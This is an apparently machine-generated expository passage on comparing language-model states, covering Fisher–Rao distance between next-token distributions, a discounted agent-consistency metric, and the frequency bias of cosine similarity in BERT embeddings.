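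For larger steps, we can compare the two distributions p and q directly using the Fisher–Rao distance, 2 · arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)). It ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to π when no token has nonzero probability under both.

| Step | Euclidean distance | Probability of "yes" | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 50% to 62% | 0.25 |
| (5, 0) to (5.5, 0) | 0.5 | 99.3% to 99.6% | 0.04 |
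| (5, 0) to (10, 0) | 5 | 99.3% to 99.995% | 0.15 |
| (0, 0) to (0, 5) | 5 | 50% to 50% | 0 |

The first step is a tenth as long as the third but changes the output more. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note that two real activations can also be close in Euclidean distance but far apart under this metric, or the reverse. They use the metric to motivate their work but don't calculate it in their experiments.

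Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula for small steps. He made 99 measurements by changing activations at three depths in 11 models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The actual KL divergence was 0.95 to 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.00. The formula should be less reliable for a step that crosses a border, because G can change sharply along the way.

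Picozzi also compared distances between whole contexts. For each of ten models, he ranked pairs of contexts by the Fisher–Rao distance between their next-token distributions, and separately by the distance between their activations. The output rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between models, while the activation rankings had a correlation of only 0.62 at the middle layer and 0.61 at the last.

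The gap between the two correlations shows that activation distances and output distances rank contexts differently in at least some models, since identical rankings in every model would make the correlations equal. It doesn't show how much the rankings differ in any one model. Some difference is unsurprising because networks can produce the same outputs from differently stretched representations. This is a single-author preprint by Picozzi, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison yet.

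A distance based on the next token also leaves out differences in later tokens. Two prompts might both continue with "the" and then lead to completely different sentences. Using such a distance is like comparing two states of an environment by their immediate rewards alone. Bisimulation metrics avoid this problem by adding up later differences too.

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that use tools over many turns. It compares two independent runs from the same conversation. At each turn, the difference is 0 if the two actions imply each other, 1 if they contradict and 0.5 otherwise. The total is the expected sum of these differences, discounted by a factor γ per turn. If two runs contradict each other half the time and agree otherwise, the total at γ = 0.9 is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, out of a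 maximum of 10.

This total is a MICo distance from a state to itself, with disagreement between actions in place of differences in reward. Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate it from a text embedding of the conversation, so they didn't test distances between the language model's own activations. When they used the estimate as a reward for further training, the agents' results varied less between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the agents made more progress on their tasks in all eight.

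### Comparing meaning with cosine similarity

Many applications use embeddings to compare texts by meaning rather than by the outputs they lead to. A search engine, for example, may return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Texts that differ in meaning can still call for the same output. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" should both be followed by "Paris". Picozzi found only a moderate correlation between the output distances that his models shared and the distances from a separate sentence encoder. It was 0.44 for prompts whose next token answers a factual question, and 0.23 after he accounted for surface similarity in the text.

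Cosine similarity is arbitrary when training doesn't fix the scale of each feature, and it can also depend on how common a word is. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an older language model that gives each word a vector based on the sentence it appears in. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, where experts had judged whether the word means the same thing in both. For instance, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water".

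They counted two uses as having the same meaning if their cosine similarity was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. This method agreed with the experts about 66% of the time. For the most common 10% of words, the experts judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine similarity above the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues found that more frequent words had lower similarity even when they looked only at pairs with the same meaning and accounted for the number of dictionary senses. These controls matter because common words also tend to have more meanings, and their vectors could be less alike for that reason. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, which also includes pairs of different words and has human ratings from 1 to 10.

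A likely cause is that BERT spreads the vectors of common words over a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing the word's ten vectors. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Two uses of a common word can therefore be further apart than two uses of a rare word, even if people consider both pairs equally similar.

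A single threshold for "same meaning" is therefore too strict for common words, too lenient for rare ones, or both. Simply adding word frequency to a linear model doesn't solve the problem. In the second dataset, the model explained 44.3% of the variation in human ratings using cosine similarity alone, and 44.6% with word frequency added.
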